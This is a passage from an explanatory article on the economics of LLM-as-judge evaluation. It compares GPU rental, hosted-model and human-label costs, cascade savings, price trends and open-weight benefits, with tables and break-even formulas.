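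On a million pairs, one percentage point of agreement is 10,000 more verdicts that match the human label. Each additional match from the large open judge therefore costs less than a cent, compared with 75 cents for a human label. Anyone who could rent the larger GPU had little reason to choose the small judge, especially for a typical evaluation of 10,000 pairs, which costs $2.10 with the small judge and $4.80 with the large one.

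PandaLM and JudgeLM also have about seven billion parameters, but they cost 29 and 41 times as much as the tuned small judge. Longer text can't explain the difference, because at Qwen2.5-7B's price per token, PandaLM's $6 would pay for 50,000 tokens per verdict. The two older judges must have run much less efficiently, so a small model is cheap only if the software serving it is efficient.

The prices also hold only if the card is always busy. Judging a million pairs for $210, at $0.99 an hour, would take one card 212 hours, or about nine days. If the card is idle three quarters of the time, each verdict costs four times as much, and the small judge loses most of its price advantage over GPT-4o mini.

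Salinas and colleagues spent about $2,100 searching 4,480 judge configurations for good settings. They estimate that testing the same configurations by the usual method, in which every judge ranks 20 models, would have cost over $2 million. The "1/1000 of the cost" in their paper's title refers to the cost of this search, not the price of judging.

### What the cascade savings leave out

Jung and colleagues report that a cascade without GPT-4 cost 12.6% as much as having GPT-4 judge every pair. The table shows this result beside three others from their tests on Chatbot Arena. A cost of 1 is the cost of having GPT-4 judge every pair once, and the last column divides the cost by the share of pairs that received a verdict.

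| Cascade | Target agreement | Relative cost | Coverage | Cost per verdict given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, GPT-3.5 | 80% | 0.126 | 68.3% | 0.18 |
| Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 80% | 0.215 | 77.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, one simulated annotator | 85% | 0.655 | 60.9% | 1.08 |
| The same, five simulated annotators | 85% | 2.849 | 63.2% | 4.51 |

These costs include only calls to OpenAI's models and leave out the cost of running Mistral-7B and Mixtral. The omission is probably minor. In the prices from Salinas and colleagues, an open judge costs at most 1% of what GPT-4 does, so even with a generous allowance for different prompts, the true figure for the first cascade is unlikely to be far above 12.6%.

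The pairs on which the cheapest cascade gives no verdict, 31.7% of the total, matter much more. Sending them to GPT-4 would raise the relative cost from 0.126 to 0.443, and GPT-4 would probably agree with people less often on these pairs than on the rest. For a set of a million pairs, having people judge the skipped ones would cost about $238,000, almost five times the price of using GPT-4 on the whole set.

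Cascades can also cost more than GPT-4. With five simulated annotators, the judges read each pair up to five times, and the cascade cost 2.85 times as much as a single GPT-4 pass. Jung and colleagues report a saving of about 40% because they compare this with GPT-4 also reading every pair five times. Even with one annotator, each verdict given at the 85% target cost slightly more than a GPT-4 verdict. In return, the user gets higher agreement than GPT-4 reaches when it judges every pair.

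The savings in any cascade depend mostly on how many pairs the first judge settles. If the first judge costs c₁ per pair, the second costs c₂, and a share s of pairs moves on, the cost per pair is

c = c₁ + s·c₂

Suppose the second judge costs $12.80 per 1,000 pairs, roughly the price of a frontier model in late 2026. A first judge that costs $0.18 and settles 40% of pairs brings the total to $7.86. One that costs ten times as much but settles 60% brings it to $6.92. When the second judge is this expensive, the reliability of the first judge's confidence matters much more than its price.

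### How cheap hosted models changed the comparison

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen an estimated 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science, for example, fell from 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. The decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years after a model first reaches a given score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the overall rate lower, at five- to tenfold a year.

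If these rates applied to judging, the cost of a million GPT-4o mini verdicts would have fallen from $1,200 to between $92 and $240 a year later, a range that includes the small judge's $210. But Roodman and Bye's benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, and the price of a given level of agreement with human preferences may follow a different trend.

Actual prices have fallen quickly too. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, by about 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) names cheap Chinese open-weight models as one source of pressure on OpenAI to justify its prices. Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Luna's successor, GPT-6 Luna, arrived in September at half the input price or less. Competition from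 open models has therefore helped make proprietary judges cheaper.

Prices for small open models have not necessarily moved the same way. In March 2026, OpenRouter's *Qwen* page listed Qwen3-8B at $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens. By August, Maxim AI's *qwen3-8b Cost Calculator* listed OpenRouter's prices for the model as $0.117 and $0.455. OpenRouter resells access to models that other companies run, so the increase may only reflect a change of supplier.

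The next table converts such prices into the cost of 1,000 verdicts. The figures are for judging each pair once, with a prompt of 1,500 tokens and a reply of 20 tokens, or 500 with written reasoning. Judging each pair in both orders doubles every figure. The prices of the two larger open models are from Doubleword's *Models & Pricing* and apply to jobs that can wait up to 24 hours. The price of GPT-6.2 Astra, a frontier model, is from *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

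| Judge | Price per million tokens, input / output | Short verdicts | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B on a rented card, 2025 | $0.12 for both | $0.18 | $0.24 |
| Qwen3-8B, hosted, March 2026 | $0.05 / $0.40 | $0.08 | $0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B, hosted, August 2026 | $0.117 / $0.455 | $0.18 | $0.40 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.16 | $0.40 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, hosted | $0.08 / $0.30 | $0.13 | $0.27 |
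| Qwen3.8 27B, hosted | $0.25 / $1.50 | $0.41 | $1.13 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $3.20 | $8.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $12.80 | $32.00 |

A million short verdicts cost about $160 from GPT-6 Luna and $180 from Qwen3-8B at its August price. The difference is too small to matter, since the two models may split the same text into different numbers of tokens. The rented GPU's price is an average over input and output tokens, so it probably understates the cost of long replies.

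The 7B judge is no longer cheaper than the cheapest proprietary model, so the choice between them depends on how well each agrees with human preferences. GPT-4o mini, released in 2024, matched five more Arena votes per hundred than the tuned small judge. If GPT-6 Luna judges at least as well as GPT-4o mini did, it is the cheaper way to exceed the small judge's agreement rate. Luna seems likely to judge that well after two years of progress, but a developer should check this on labelled pairs.

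A 7B judge is still cheaper for someone who already owns a suitable card that would otherwise be idle. If the card draws 300 watts and takes 212 hours to judge a million pairs, it uses about 64 kilowatt-hours, or roughly $10 of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The frontier model GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $12,800 for a million short verdicts, about 70 times as much as Qwen3-8B.

### Benefits that don't depend on price

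A judge with downloaded weights is most valuable for measurements that continue for years. Arena-Hard's public collection includes answers from 57 models. If its judge disappeared, the maintainers would have to rejudge all 57 with a replacement before they could compare a new model with the old ones. At $25 per model, this would cost $1,425, which is affordable, but any conclusions based on the old scores would also need checking. Salinas and colleagues recommend open judges for community leaderboards partly because a proprietary judge might become unavailable or more expensive.

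A long-running leaderboard will eventually need a new judge as chatbots improve. With open weights, the maintainers can choose when to switch and can run both judges for a while.

The price of hosted judges is irrelevant to users who can't send text to an outside company. But reproducibility and privacy don't favor a small model over a large open one, because a 70B model's weights also stay the same and it can run just as privately. Size matters only when hardware is limited, for instance to a single consumer graphics card. A hospital that can afford a server with more memory would probably get better verdicts from a larger model.

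The case for small judges is stronger in training a chatbot than in testing one, because training can require far more verdicts. Salinas and colleagues give two examples of model judges used in training. Meta used an earlier version of Llama 3 to select the best of several answers, and the developers of Tülu 3, an open chatbot, used a model judge to label preference data. If a developer generated 16 answers to each of 100,000 requests and needed one verdict per answer, the 1.6 million verdicts would cost about $290 with Qwen3-8B and $20,500 with GPT-6.2 Astra, at the prices for short verdicts.

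GPT-6 Luna would cost only $260, but the developer already has machines for training and can run a 7B judge on them without waiting for an outside service. However, training can repeat the judge's mistakes on a large scale. If the judge overrates long answers, the chatbot learns to write them, and the same judge will then rate the chatbot as improved.

### The cost of checking a judge, and of trusting a bad one

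Jung and colleagues used about 500 human labels to calibrate their cascade on Chatbot Arena. At 75 cents each, 500 labels cost $375, which is more than the cost of a million verdicts from a small judge. Three votes per pair would raise the total to $1,125, not including the cost of finding good annotators. The 21 people Jung and colleagues recruited to relabel some of their Arena pairs needed a bachelor's degree and a score above 80% on a test of ten examples.

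A frontier judge needs the same check, so developers have to pay for labels with either kind of judge. That makes the price of the verdicts less important. A developer who has paid $375 for labels and wants 10,000 verdicts will spend $1.80 more on Qwen3-8B or $128 more on GPT-6.2 Astra. The developer can also use the labels to test several judges, as long as they don't rely on the winning judge's score on the same pairs.

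Running a model oneself also takes an engineer's time. If the set-up costs F and each verdict saves c_hosted − c_own, the number of verdicts needed to recover the expense is

N = F / (c_hosted − c_own)

Ten hours at $100 an hour makes F $1,000. A 7B judge on a rented card recovers that after about 80,000 verdicts if it replaces GPT-6.2 Astra. It never recovers it if it replaces GPT-6 Luna, because the rented card costs slightly more per verdict. In 2025, the tuned small judge would have needed a million verdicts to recover the same amount by replacing GPT-4o mini.

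The savings in human labels are also smaller than the opening comparison suggests if the developer wants an unbiased result. Adding a judge with 75% agreement to 1,000 human labels makes them as useful as at most 1,333 labels, so the judge saves no more than $250 at 75 cents per label. A judge with 80% agreement saves up to about $420. Saving hundreds of thousands of dollars requires using the judge's verdicts without correcting them.

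Suppose a developer uses 10,000 verdicts to decide which of two chatbots to release. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $126 more than Qwen3-8B. If it lowers the risk of choosing the wrong chatbot by one percentage point, it is worth the extra money whenever a wrong choice would cost more than $12,600. But a frontier judge may share the small judge's bias towards, say, longer answers, and then the extra spending would not lower that risk. The same $126 would pay for 168 human labels, enough to detect a bias that shifts a chatbot's win rate by 16 percentage points.
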